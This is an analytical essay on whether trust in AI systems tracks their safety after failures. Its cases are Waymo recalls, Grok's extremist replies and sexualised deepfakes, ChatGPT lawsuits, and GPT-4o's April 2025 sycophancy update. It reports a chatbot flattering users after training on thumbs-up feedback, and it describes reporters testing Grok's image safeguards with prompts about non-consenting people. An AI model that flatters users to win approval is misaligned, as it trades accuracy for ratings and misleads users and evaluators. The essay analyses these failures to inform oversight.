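YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) reports that Americans' impression of Waymo, which is closer to trust, fell during 2026, while their willingness to consider using it, which is closer to reliance, rose. Waymo was opening in new cities, so more people had a practical reason to consider it. USC Schaeffer also reports that women in Los Angeles were more likely to feel safe from harassment or crime in a driverless taxi (21%) than in one with a driver (13%). People can want to use a service for that reason even if they think worse of how it drives.

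Advertising may have contributed too. MediaPost's *Ride Share Companies Waymo, Lyft Lean Into Safety, Cost Savings* (2026) reported in mid-June that Waymo was launching its first national brand campaign, timed to the football World Cup. That was within days of a recall of 3,871 of its cars. An assessor who relied on impression would conclude that something had gone wrong at Waymo in 2026, while one who relied on consideration would conclude that things were going well. The IIHS data can't show which conclusion was closer to the truth.

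### Did Waymo's fixes work?

Recalls allow a narrower comparison, because an assessor can ask whether a particular failure happened again after a particular fix.

In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars kept driving past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. In one case a pupil had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the failures to software that prioritized keeping out of other vehicles' way over staying stopped for the bus. Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025).

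The school district did not believe the problem was over. It had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, and according to The Robot Report, five of them came after Waymo had assured it of a software fix. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while pupils travelled to and from school. Waymo refused because it considered its fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But Waymo had already received its 20th citation on 1 December, two weeks after telling the district it had fixed the issue, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026) reports that the district had counted 24 by January. Education Week (2026) gives 23, and adds that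 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, opened an inquiry on 23 January.

The November update didn't eliminate the failure, and these counts don't establish whether it made the failure rarer. There were 19 violations in roughly the first 13 weeks of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In the eight weeks after the update, about three of which were school holidays, there were about five, or one per school week. With so few violations, that drop could easily be chance, and nobody has published how many stopped school buses the cars met in either period. Bauranov, writing in summer 2026, puts the total for the school year at more than 20, which would fit a sharp improvement after January but is too vague to establish one.

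The freeway failures are easier to date. The Washington Times (2026) reports the spring incidents, and *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a copy of the federal recall notice, gives the repair dates. Rivers (2026) reports the autumn incidents in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
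| 11 and 19 April | Waymo's cars enter freeway construction zones near Phoenix six times |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| May | Waymo pauses freeway driving in several cities |
| 16 June | Waymo begins installing new software |
| 25 June | Freeway service resumes |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | Three more |
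| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
| Late November | Waymo recalls 4,488 cars, with no final fix for closed lanes |

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software caused the spring failures by failing to recognise construction zones or giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. California's DMV treated the November incidents as a recurrence. The DMV's spokesman said they came after "corrective actions" for similar incidents on 18 May (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, 2026). Another car had apparently tried to get past police who were slowing traffic on a freeway. Waymo stopped using freeways in its other markets too. It pointed out that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of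 troubling incidents*, 2026).

The autumn incidents in these records began more than three months after freeway service resumed, so an assessor who checked in September might have called the June fix a success. As with the school buses, no public count shows how many closed lanes the cars passed correctly. The fleet was also growing, which would produce more incidents even at a constant rate.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April, but it still had no permanent remedy when it recalled 3,791 vehicles in May (NHTSA, 2026). Limits like these, or a ban on freeway driving, don't make the car more capable. But they can reliably reduce risk, and outsiders can check them far more easily than they can check new software.

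Waymo's cars can have 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still do things that almost no attentive human would, such as repeatedly driving past stopped school buses. Bauranov warns that comparing crash rates with those of human drivers can obscure failures specific to machines. The IIHS study provides particularly little evidence about freeways, because Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025. Someone who trusted Waymo on city streets but not near roadworks in November 2026 would have had well-calibrated trust, but no national poll included a question about roadworks.

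Cruise's pullover and Waymo's school-bus violations also have a similar cause, since in both cases the software acted to avoid obstructing traffic. San Franciscans had complained loudly about driverless taxis blocking streets, and Koopman suggests this criticism may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move out of the way quickly. This is speculation about Cruise's motives, but if it is right, Cruise's attempt to please the public made its cars more dangerous in a situation the public hadn't thought about.

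### Testing Tesla's fix

Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because NHTSA had found that Autopilot didn't do enough to prevent misuse, such as drivers not paying attention. The remedy was a software update with more prominent warnings and extra checks on the driver.

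In April 2024 NHTSA closed its original investigation, which had linked misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes, and opened a new one into whether Tesla's update was an adequate remedy. Its main reasons were crashes in cars that already had the update and the results of its own preliminary tests on updated cars. Tesla had also said that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it. By May 2024 NHTSA had identified 20 crashes in updated cars.

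To calculate a recurrence rate from the twenty crashes, NHTSA would need to know how many miles people drove with Autopilot switched on before and after the update. Testing the cars avoids some of this difficulty, because an engineer can look away from the road on a test track and check whether the car detects it, without waiting for anyone to crash. This shows whether the mechanism works, but not how much difference it makes to ordinary drivers.

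Bauranov notes that Tesla's incident summaries in the federal database are redacted, so independent researchers couldn't read and classify them as Teoh and colleagues did with other companies' summaries.

High trust in Autopilot is also part of the hazard. IIHS warns that many drivers trust systems like it too much and that supervising them is monotonous. If Tesla's announcement of a recall fix had raised drivers' trust, they might have watched the road less carefully, which could have increased the danger even if the software had slightly improved.

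### Comparing the cases

The table shows what is known about each case. For Cruise and Waymo, officials' actions are the most clearly dated evidence of lost trust, because none of the polls surveyed the same people before and after an incident.

| Case | Failure | Response | Change in trust | Later safety record | Missing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | Taxi dragged a trapped pedestrian | Recall, apology, departures, outside investigation | California suspended its permits; national confidence index 37 in 2023 and 39 in 2024 | None, as driverless service didn't resume | Mileage; any test of the fix on the road; trust in Cruise itself |
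| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | Cars passed stopped buses | Software update, then recall | Austin's school district asked it to stop driving at school times | Four or five more violations by January 2026 | Number of buses encountered; trust among Austin residents |
| Waymo, floods, 2026 | Cars might not stop for flooded lanes | Weather limits and new maps | Impression fell and consideration rose during 2026, with no link to a particular incident | No figures on recurrence | Permanent remedy; recurrence rate |
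| Waymo, freeways, 2026 | Cars entered construction zones | Pause, update and recall, then withdrawal from freeways | As for floods; California barred it from freeways | 11 more incidents in October and November, without injuries | Closed lanes encountered; polls after the ban |
| Tesla Autopilot, 2023 | System did too little to prevent misuse | Software update through a recall | NHTSA questioned the remedy; no before-and-after poll of drivers | 20 crashes in updated cars by May 2024 | Autopilot miles before and after the update |

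Officials' distrust was more informative than the public's. The national confidence index hardly moved between 2023 and 2026, whereas California acted two days after the 9 November incidents and restricted only the type of road where the failures had occurred. Austin's school district was worried about one manoeuvre at certain times of day, and cameras on its buses recorded what Waymo's cars did. The district still distrusted Waymo after the company declared the problem fixed, and the cameras then recorded more violations.

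## What happened after chatbot failures?

Waymo's crash rate is calculated from two public numbers, crashes and miles driven. Outsiders usually lack the equivalent numbers for a chatbot, failures and conversations. A developer can count its system's conversations, but outsiders seldom learn how many touched on a dangerous subject. Without that number, they can't tell whether ten reported failures came from a thousand risky conversations or a hundred million, which would justify very different levels of trust.

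A chatbot can also change without anyone outside the company knowing. In early 2025 Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, named Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X. Someone at its developer, xAI (now SpaceX Super Intelligence), then altered the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, to shield the two men. xAI removed the change and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. The company said the prompt was the same as before, but The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that tests in April still didn't produce the old criticism. The Decoder suspects that xAI was also steering Grok by other means, such as further training. If so, an assessor who checked only the prompt would have missed the change.

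Users may also not recognise the harm. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the drug that was keeping her alive. If they are right, she may have had no more warning than the pharmacy's customer did.

### Grok's prompt and xAI's promises

On 14 May 2025 Grok began writing about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to questions about baseball and a picture of a dog. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, which it said had bypassed its review process. In remarks quoted by IT-Online, it promised to publish Grok's prompts so that anyone could inspect them, add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a team to respond around the clock to bad answers. The company hoped that publishing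 the prompts would "strengthen your trust in Grok".

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies. The xAI team apologised and gave a detailed explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces. A software update on the night of 7 July had brought back old instructions and was live for 16 hours. One instruction told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so it echoed extremists. xAI said it had removed the old code and restructured the whole system, and it published the new prompt.

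The May promises did little to prevent this. xAI says the old instructions came from a separate piece of code, so someone reading the published prompt might not have seen them. Extra checks on employees who edit the prompt could have missed them for the same reason. Round-the-clock monitoring should have helped whatever the cause, and xAI says it noticed the bad answers on the morning of 8 July. Without the monitoring team, the update might have stayed live for more than 16 hours, but that is already a long time for a chatbot that replies in public.

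The July statement was a much better repair message than most. In it, xAI named the instructions responsible and explained that it had found them through experiments in which it removed parts of the system. Outsiders could test whether those instructions made the model produce similar replies, but they couldn't as easily check that xAI had restructured the system or that no other forgotten instructions remained.

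Outsiders also had trouble keeping a record of the failures. The Decoder reports that X appeared to have systematically deleted Grok's "white genocide" replies. Deleting offensive posts may be responsible, but it leaves fewer examples for anyone who wants to count failures or test whether the same questions still cause them.

### The sexualised images of 2026

Grok's next major failure involved pictures. xAI had added an image generator in summer 2025 with a "spicy mode" for adult content, according to Desmarais (2026). In December, xAI gave all users tools for generating and editing images. Many used them to digitally undress real women in photographs, and some of the resulting images appeared to show children.

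Unusually, outsiders could estimate the scale, because Grok posted so many of the images publicly. IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law* (2026) gives the figures that Canada's privacy commissioner cited. At one point, users could create and share more than 6,000 sexualised images an hour. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had generated about 3 million such images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children.

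X blamed users in its first official response. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reported on 5 January that X had not apologized for what Grok could do and had threatened to suspend people who asked for illegal images. A few days later, X stopped non-paying users from generating images through Grok's public account. On 14 January, it announced new restrictions to prevent Grok from undressing images of real people. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) describes these restrictions as a response to the global backlash.

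Nine Reuters reporters then tested the restrictions. They gave Grok photographs of themselves and each other wearing clothes, and asked it to show them in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They often added that the person pictured hadn't consented, was vulnerable or would be humiliated. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) between 14 and 16 January, and for 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January. Reuters also gave the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and none of them produced an image.

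The drop from 82% to 67% is weak evidence of improvement. If nothing had changed, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten, and the second set of prompts may have been harder or easier than the first. xAI didn't say whether it had changed anything between the two rounds. Of the 24 prompts that didn't produce the requested image, only seven led to a message calling the request inappropriate. The others led to results such as error messages, silence or pictures of different people, so some of the apparent refusals may have been malfunctions.

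The restrictions worked best on Grok's public account, which Reuters found was no longer producing the same flood of sexualised images. They were much less effective in private conversations with the chatbot. A person who judged Grok by what appeared on X would have had first-hand evidence of improvement but would still have overestimated how much the system had changed.

Some governments restored access on similar evidence. Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines had blocked Grok in January. The Philippines lifted its block on 21 January after xAI promised to remove certain tools, and Malaysia followed two days later after X announced its new measures. Reuters ran its second round of tests the following week. Those tests don't prove that the governments were wrong, since the reporters were in the United States and Britain, and X had promised stricter limits in countries where such images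 are illegal. But an assessor can learn little from the governments' renewed trust beyond what X had already announced. The European Commission said it would assess the changes carefully, and opened an investigation on 26 January.

Later evidence is harder to interpret. Desmarais reports a think tank's finding that most of the user-generated Grok content it analysed in mid-January showed nudity or sexual activity, but pictures of imaginary adults are a different problem from pictures of real people who haven't consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the platform. Images can stay online long after a system stops making them, so their presence is clearer evidence of poor moderation than of a failed fix. To measure the effect of the restrictions, an assessor would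 need to repeat the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate for an equally long period after 14 January, with private images included.

Official investigations into Grok took months. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada opened its case on 15 January and published its findings on 11 June (*Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA*, 2026). Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026) reports that the commissioner thought the company had made some changes but hadn't gone far enough. In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom (2026) was still giving updates on its own Grok investigation in October.

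In November, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports Virginia's claim that X's January statements about the restrictions were false or misleading because people could still make the images through Grok's separate app and website. Virginia also alleges that the earlier limit on non-paying users simply made the images profitable. The company replied that it had acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. No court has yet decided who is right. Both states rely heavily on news reports, so their lawsuits don't independently confirm what journalists had found.

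xAI has also maintained that users are responsible. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July the company sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, the first case of its kind. Blame matters less for estimating future harm than it does in court, because if one person can get Grok to make such images, others probably can too until someone changes the system.

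xAI's July 2025 remedy had nothing to do with images, so the events of January 2026 don't show whether it worked. Antisemitic posts and undressed photographs would count as separate failures in any recurrence rate. Yet someone who had concluded in July that xAI released features without adequate safeguards would have been less surprised in January than someone who had read the technical explanation and considered the matter closed. Distrust of a company can predict a new kind of failure, which a test of the last fix can't do. It would be easy to make too much of this, because Grok is a single case and its later failures are the reason people still discuss the earlier ones.

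### Lawsuits over ChatGPT and suicide

In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. Other families have sued since. In June 2026 a Canadian mother made a similar allegation about her daughter, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). In October Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, over the death of a 15-year-old and harm to people's mental health.

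These later suits are allegations and don't establish that OpenAI's safeguards failed. A family may also sue long after the conversations in question, so a case filed in October 2026 could concern a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI replaced a year earlier. An assessor would have to sort the cases by the date of the conversations and the model involved, whereas news coverage and public opinion follow the filing date. Trust could therefore fall because of a fault that OpenAI has already fixed.

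Each safeguard also covers only some of the possible failures. Parental controls protect a teenager only if a parent sets them up, and they wouldn't have helped an adult woman who asked how to come off her epilepsy drug. A filter for signs of suicidal thinking wouldn't have helped her either, since a question about reducing a dose needn't contain any. If her parents' account is accurate, her death belongs to a different category from the 2025 case, although both would lower people's trust in the same product.

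Even a perfect list of deaths would not give a rate of harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 million people use a chatbot and that 50,000 of them would die by suicide each year if it didn't exist. If the chatbot prevented 1,000 of those deaths and caused 500 others, there would be 500 fewer deaths a year, but 500 families would have grounds to sue. If it prevented 500 and caused 1,000, there would be 500 more deaths a year, and 1,000 families would have grounds to sue. Lawsuits bring to light only some of the deaths a chatbot causes. Most of the people it saves will never know that they would otherwise have died, and they don't appear in court records.

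Written test conversations would be more useful here than lawsuits. Testers can play a distressed teenager or a patient who wants to stop a medicine, and clinicians can score the answers without knowing which version of the model gave them. If testers used the same conversations before and after a safeguard was added, they could see whether it had changed the answers. They would need long conversations as well as single questions, because a chatbot may respond well to a first mention of suicide and badly after hours of discussion. They would also need to test harmless questions, since a chatbot that refused to discuss medicines or sadness would score well on safety while failing many people who needed help.

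### What the 2026 polls measured

The opinion data from 2026 mostly concern AI in general, AI companies and the people who run them. In August, CNBC and Generation Lab published a survey of more than 1,000 US adults aged 18 to 34. One question, "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?", listed nine executives. Wilkins (2026) reports the results in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*. The table shows some of these results beside Reuters' tests of the companies' chatbots.

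| Person | Main connection | "Don't trust" | Sexualised images in Reuters' January tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Karp | Palantir | 81% | Not tested |
| Peter Thiel | Investor, co-founder of Palantir | 79% | Not tested |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 71% | None |
| Elon Musk | xAI | 70% | 74 of 98 prompts |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | 69% | None |

Seven months after the Grok scandal, young Americans distrusted Musk about as much as they distrusted two executives whose chatbots had produced none of the images. The sample was about 1,000 people, so differences of one or two percentage points could easily be due to chance. The two men they distrusted most are best known for Palantir, which sells data analysis to governments and businesses and has no popular chatbot. Respondents were probably thinking about much more than the safety of a particular product, including politics, privacy and wealth.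 That may be a reasonable way to answer a question about acting responsibly, but their answers are a poor guide to whether Grok is safer than it was in January.

Only 35% trusted Microsoft's Satya Nadella, who ranked highest. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes the same wariness of AI and its executives on both sides of the Atlantic.

*New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five people in Britain said they weren't fans of the AI giants. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that tobacco and gambling companies are far more unpopular. The comparison suggests a limit to what such polls can measure. People dislike tobacco companies for reasons other than expecting cigarettes to malfunction, and smokers who think badly of the industry still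 buy from it.

On 13 November, YouGov asked Americans how trustworthy they considered the leaders of "major AI companies" as a group (*How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders*, 2026). Like the driverless-car confidence index, this question can't isolate a loss of trust in one company.

None of these polls isolates the effect of one incident. A single survey in August can't show what people thought in December, before the sexualised images, and an annual series would mix the effects of Grok's failures with those of lawsuits, job losses, new products and elections. To isolate one incident's effect, pollsters would have to question the same people about the same named chatbot shortly before and after it. Since nobody can predict incidents, that means asking about many chatbots all the time.

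### Why people use systems they distrust

People have kept adopting chatbots despite this low opinion of the companies. Like the pharmacy customer who goes back only to ask about hay fever tablets, someone can think Sam Altman is irresponsible and still ask ChatGPT to rewrite a cover letter. Chatbot use can rise through tasks like that without anyone becoming more willing to trust a chatbot's advice about their medicines.

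Workers seem more likely to use AI in countries where people trust it more. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) plots trust in AI in 2025 against the share of workers who use it intentionally. India and Nigeria rank highest on both, while Germany, Slovakia and the Czech Republic are comparatively low on both. As with riding in driverless cars, trust could lead to use, use could lead to trust, or something else, such as optimism about the economy, may raise both. But an assessor can't use a difference between India and Germany to interpret a rise in one chatbot's use a month after it failed. German workers may also trust AI less for reasons other than worse experiences with the same software.

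In January 2026, a surge in use of Grok was part of the harm, because people were using its image tools to produce thousands of sexualised pictures an hour. An assessor who treated heavy use as evidence of trust would have rated Grok most highly in the week when it was doing the most damage. The women in the photographs weren't necessarily Grok users, so measures of users' trust or satisfaction could have missed them.

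### When one company's failure lowers trust in another

The similar scores for Musk, Altman and Zuckerberg are consistent with distrust spreading from company to company, but they don't prove it, because people may have separate reasons for distrusting each man. To prove it, a study would have to show that trust in ChatGPT, for example, fell after a failure that involved only Grok.

If distrust spreads from one chatbot to others, trust becomes weaker evidence about a particular system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trust in a company's chatbot drops in 80% of the months in which that chatbot has a serious failure. If people pay little attention to rivals' failures, trust also drops in 10% of the months in which only a rival's chatbot fails. A drop then has a likelihood ratio of 8 and raises an assessor's probability that this company's chatbot failed from 50% to 89%. If people tend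 to blame the whole industry, and trust drops in 60% of the months in which only a rival's chatbot fails, the ratio is only 1.33 and the probability rises to 57%.

Comparing companies could help show how much of a loss of trust is specific to one company. Trust in the pharmacy's chatbot fell by 27 points. If trust in a competitor's chatbot fell by 15 points at the same time, the 12-point difference would be a better measure of what customers had concluded about the pharmacy in particular. Trust in a company's chatbot might also recover along with the whole industry's reputation, even if the company's own fix had failed.

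Subtracting the competitor's 15 points would be a mistake if customers had good reason to worry about both chatbots. Many companies build their chatbots on a language model from one of a few developers. If both pharmacies use the same model, a dangerous answer from one chatbot is evidence about the other, and the second pharmacy's customers should trust its chatbot less until someone has tested it. But the rival chatbots that Reuters tested produced no sexualised images, so anyone who trusted them less on that point because of Grok was mistaken.

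## Can a developer raise trust without making its system safer?

Trust in a system can change without any change in its safety, even when no one intends it. For example, a scandal at one company can lower trust in its rivals. Trust and safety are likely to diverge further if a regulator or a board starts to reward a company for being trusted, because the company then has a reason to look for the easiest way to raise its measured trust.

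### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed a version of this problem in British monetary policy in the 1970s. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives his original statement that a statistical pattern tends to break down once "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People usually shorten this to say that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

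The collapse could happen in the invented example of the pharmacists who studied the chatbot's update. Their trust came back after 80% of fixes that worked and 20% of fixes that didn't, which gave a likelihood ratio of 4. Now suppose a regulator announces that the chatbot may relaunch once pharmacists trust it. A company with a useless fix then has a strong incentive to send them hand-picked test results. Although the pharmacists judge evidence as well as before, their trust starts to come back after 60% of useless fixes. The ratio falls to 1.33, and a rebound in trust raises the assessor's probability of a real fix from 50% to only 57%, instead of 80%. An assessor who relied on a ratio estimated from earlier years would be far too confident.

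The tendency Goodhart described doesn't affect every target equally. If pharmacists tested chatbots themselves, with questions the companies hadn't seen, and trusted only those that passed, rewarding companies for that trust would encourage them to fix their chatbots.

### Paying a developer for trust

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models what happens when someone has several tasks and an employer can measure only some of them. One of its examples is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and writing to drill the basic skills on the test. A few might cheat. In 1989 a geography teacher in South Carolina was caught giving her pupils answers to the statewide tests to improve her own performance rating.

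A developer deciding what to do after an incident faces a similar choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has 10 units of money to spend. A unit spent on messages raises trust by three points. A unit spent on repairs raises trust by one point, because a few customers notice the difference, and prevents five dangerous answers a year. If the developer spends x units on repairs,

trust gained = 3(10 − x) + x = 30 − 2x

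dangerous answers prevented = 5x

| Spending | Trust gained | Dangerous answers prevented per year |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on messages | 30 points | 0 |
| Half on each | 20 points | 25 |
| Everything on repairs | 10 points | 50 |

If developers aren't paid for trust and each splits its budget evenly between repairs and messages, trust is an excellent guide to safety. A developer with twice the budget gains twice as much trust and prevents twice as many dangerous answers. But if developers earn a bonus for each point of trust, they forgo two points for every unit they spend on repairs instead of messages. They therefore put their whole budget into messages, whether the bonus is $1 or $1 million a point. An assessor who ranked the three developers in the table by trust would rank the least safe first and the safest last.

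A regulator can solve the problem by also paying for safety, if someone can measure safety. Suppose it pays a bonus of a for each point of trust and s for each dangerous answer prevented. A unit of messages then earns 3a, and a unit of repairs earns a + 5s. Repairs earn more only if s is greater than 0.4a, so the safety bonus the regulator needs to pay rises with the trust bonus.

When nobody can measure safety, Holmstrom and Milgrom's answer is to stop paying extra for the task that can be measured. In their example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes remodelling on time but not how careful the builder is. They assume that the builder will do some work without a bonus and doesn't mind how it is divided between punctuality and care, and that the job is worthless without any care. A bonus for punctuality would then draw all of the builder's effort away from care, so the best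 contract is a fixed fee.

They also give a formula for less extreme cases, in which the worker does some of each task. If the worker doesn't mind risk, it simplifies to

best bonus for the measured task = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of a little more of the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more of the unmeasured one. The fraction C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much of the unmeasured task the worker gives up for each extra unit of the measured one. Suppose an extra unit of messages (the measured task) is worth 1 to the public, an extra unit of repairs (the unmeasured task) is worth 4, and each unit of messages displaces half a unit of repairs. The best bonus is then 1 − (4 × 0.5) = −1, so in theory the regulator should fine the company for being trusted. In practice the company could avoid the fine by making itself less trusted, which costs nothing, and Holmstrom and Milgrom show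 that the best bonus in cases like this can be zero.

The argument depends on messages and repairs competing for the same money or attention. If repairs make messages more effective, for instance by giving a company impressive test results to publish, C₁₂ can be negative and the formula gives a larger bonus. Nobody seems to have measured which case is more common among AI developers, or whether a message raises trust three times as much as a repair does. The example also leaves out other reasons developers have to make repairs, such as lawsuits and a dislike of hurting people.

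### Messages, surveys and selected facts

A company can raise trust without saying anything false by choosing which facts to release. Cruise showed journalists genuine footage of its taxi's crash, but the footage ended at about the moment of impact. Similarly, the pharmacy could publish its chatbot's overall accuracy and leave out its accuracy on drug interactions.

A developer can also raise its reported trust through the way it runs surveys. If the pharmacy had commissioned a poll only in the third month, it could have reported 60% trust and never mentioned the 35%. There is no well-documented case of an AI developer timing or wording a trust survey to get a better result, but developers have plenty of opportunity to do so. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer questions without having an opinion, or construct one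 on the spot from the context. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from two sets of human ratings of AI answers, the majority verdict on what was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The raters were judging harm rather than trust, and Ghafouri and colleagues had a good reason to exclude some of them, but a company could exclude respondents just to raise its trust score.

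The easiest way for a developer to raise trust without making its system safer is probably to announce a fix that nobody can check. The update message that worked so well in Pareek and colleagues' experiment described an update that hadn't been made, and outsiders couldn't easily check xAI's claim that it had restructured Grok.

Companies can also get systematic advice on what to say. W. Timothy Coombs's situational crisis communication theory, a standard framework in public relations, sorts crises by how much people blame the organisation. They blame it little when it is itself a victim, for example of product tampering, somewhat more for a technical fault, and most for human error or misconduct. Coombs recommends that companies accept more responsibility as blame increases, moving from denials and excuses towards apology and compensation. A company with previous crises or a bad reputation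 should expect more blame for the same event.

Coombs puts warning people about the danger ahead of protecting the company's reputation, so his theory isn't a guide to deceiving them. But the response he recommends depends on whom people blame, and a company can influence that. The pharmacy has an obvious reason to describe its incident as a technical fault rather than a test that managers skipped, even if both descriptions are accurate. Similarly, xAI had reason to blame an employee, and X had reason to blame its users. If the chief executive's apology suits the public mood perfectly, the assessor has evidence of the pharmacy's skill in public relations but not of its AI system's safety.

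### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The AI system itself can also win undeserved approval. A chatbot is sycophantic when it flatters users or agrees with them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* describes sycophantic models as tailoring their answers to "exploit quirks in the human evaluators". The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and withdrew it within days.

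OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), explains how that feedback came to influence the model.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main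 reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good before the launch, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the pre-launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the new version despite the testers' doubts because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

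OpenAI trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up clicks, and its A/B tests also measure those clicks, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that has become better at getting thumbs-up clicks will tend to do well in such a test whether or not its advice has improved. The expert testers' doubts were more informative because nobody had trained the model to please them.

OpenAI seems to have believed that it was improving the product, so it would be unfair to call this a plot to inflate trust. User feedback also helped to expose the mistake. The company spent the two days after the release was complete reviewing feedback, early usage and other signals, and by Sunday it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. But excessive flattery is unusually easy to notice,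 because it appears in ordinary conversations and users can recognise it without expertise. Two days of feedback would have been much less likely to reveal a fault in answers about drug interactions.

Outsiders could also check more of the second account than of the first. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison called the first "relatively thin" and welcomed the second as resembling a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025). In the first, OpenAI promised "more guardrails" to increase honesty, with no measure of success and no deadline. In the second, it promised to describe the known limitations of each update, and anyone can check whether it does. It also promised to block launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when user tests looked good. That promise is more important but harder to verify, since outsiders rarely hear about blocked launches.

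OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no test for it in the process for deciding whether to launch. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described this kind of gap in a 1977 paper on formal structure as "myth and ceremony". They argued that organisations often adopt policies and procedures because outsiders expect them, and so look legitimate. If following the procedures would interfere with daily work, staff keep the two separate and avoid close inspection. This can happen without anyone being cynical. xAI's review process for prompt changes may be a clearer example, because the company said an employee had bypassed it.

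Someone who had read only these companies' policies would have trusted them too much. After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, which would connect its written commitment to launch decisions. An assessor could check whether a safety procedure affects decisions by asking when it last delayed a launch.

### Does flattery raise trust?

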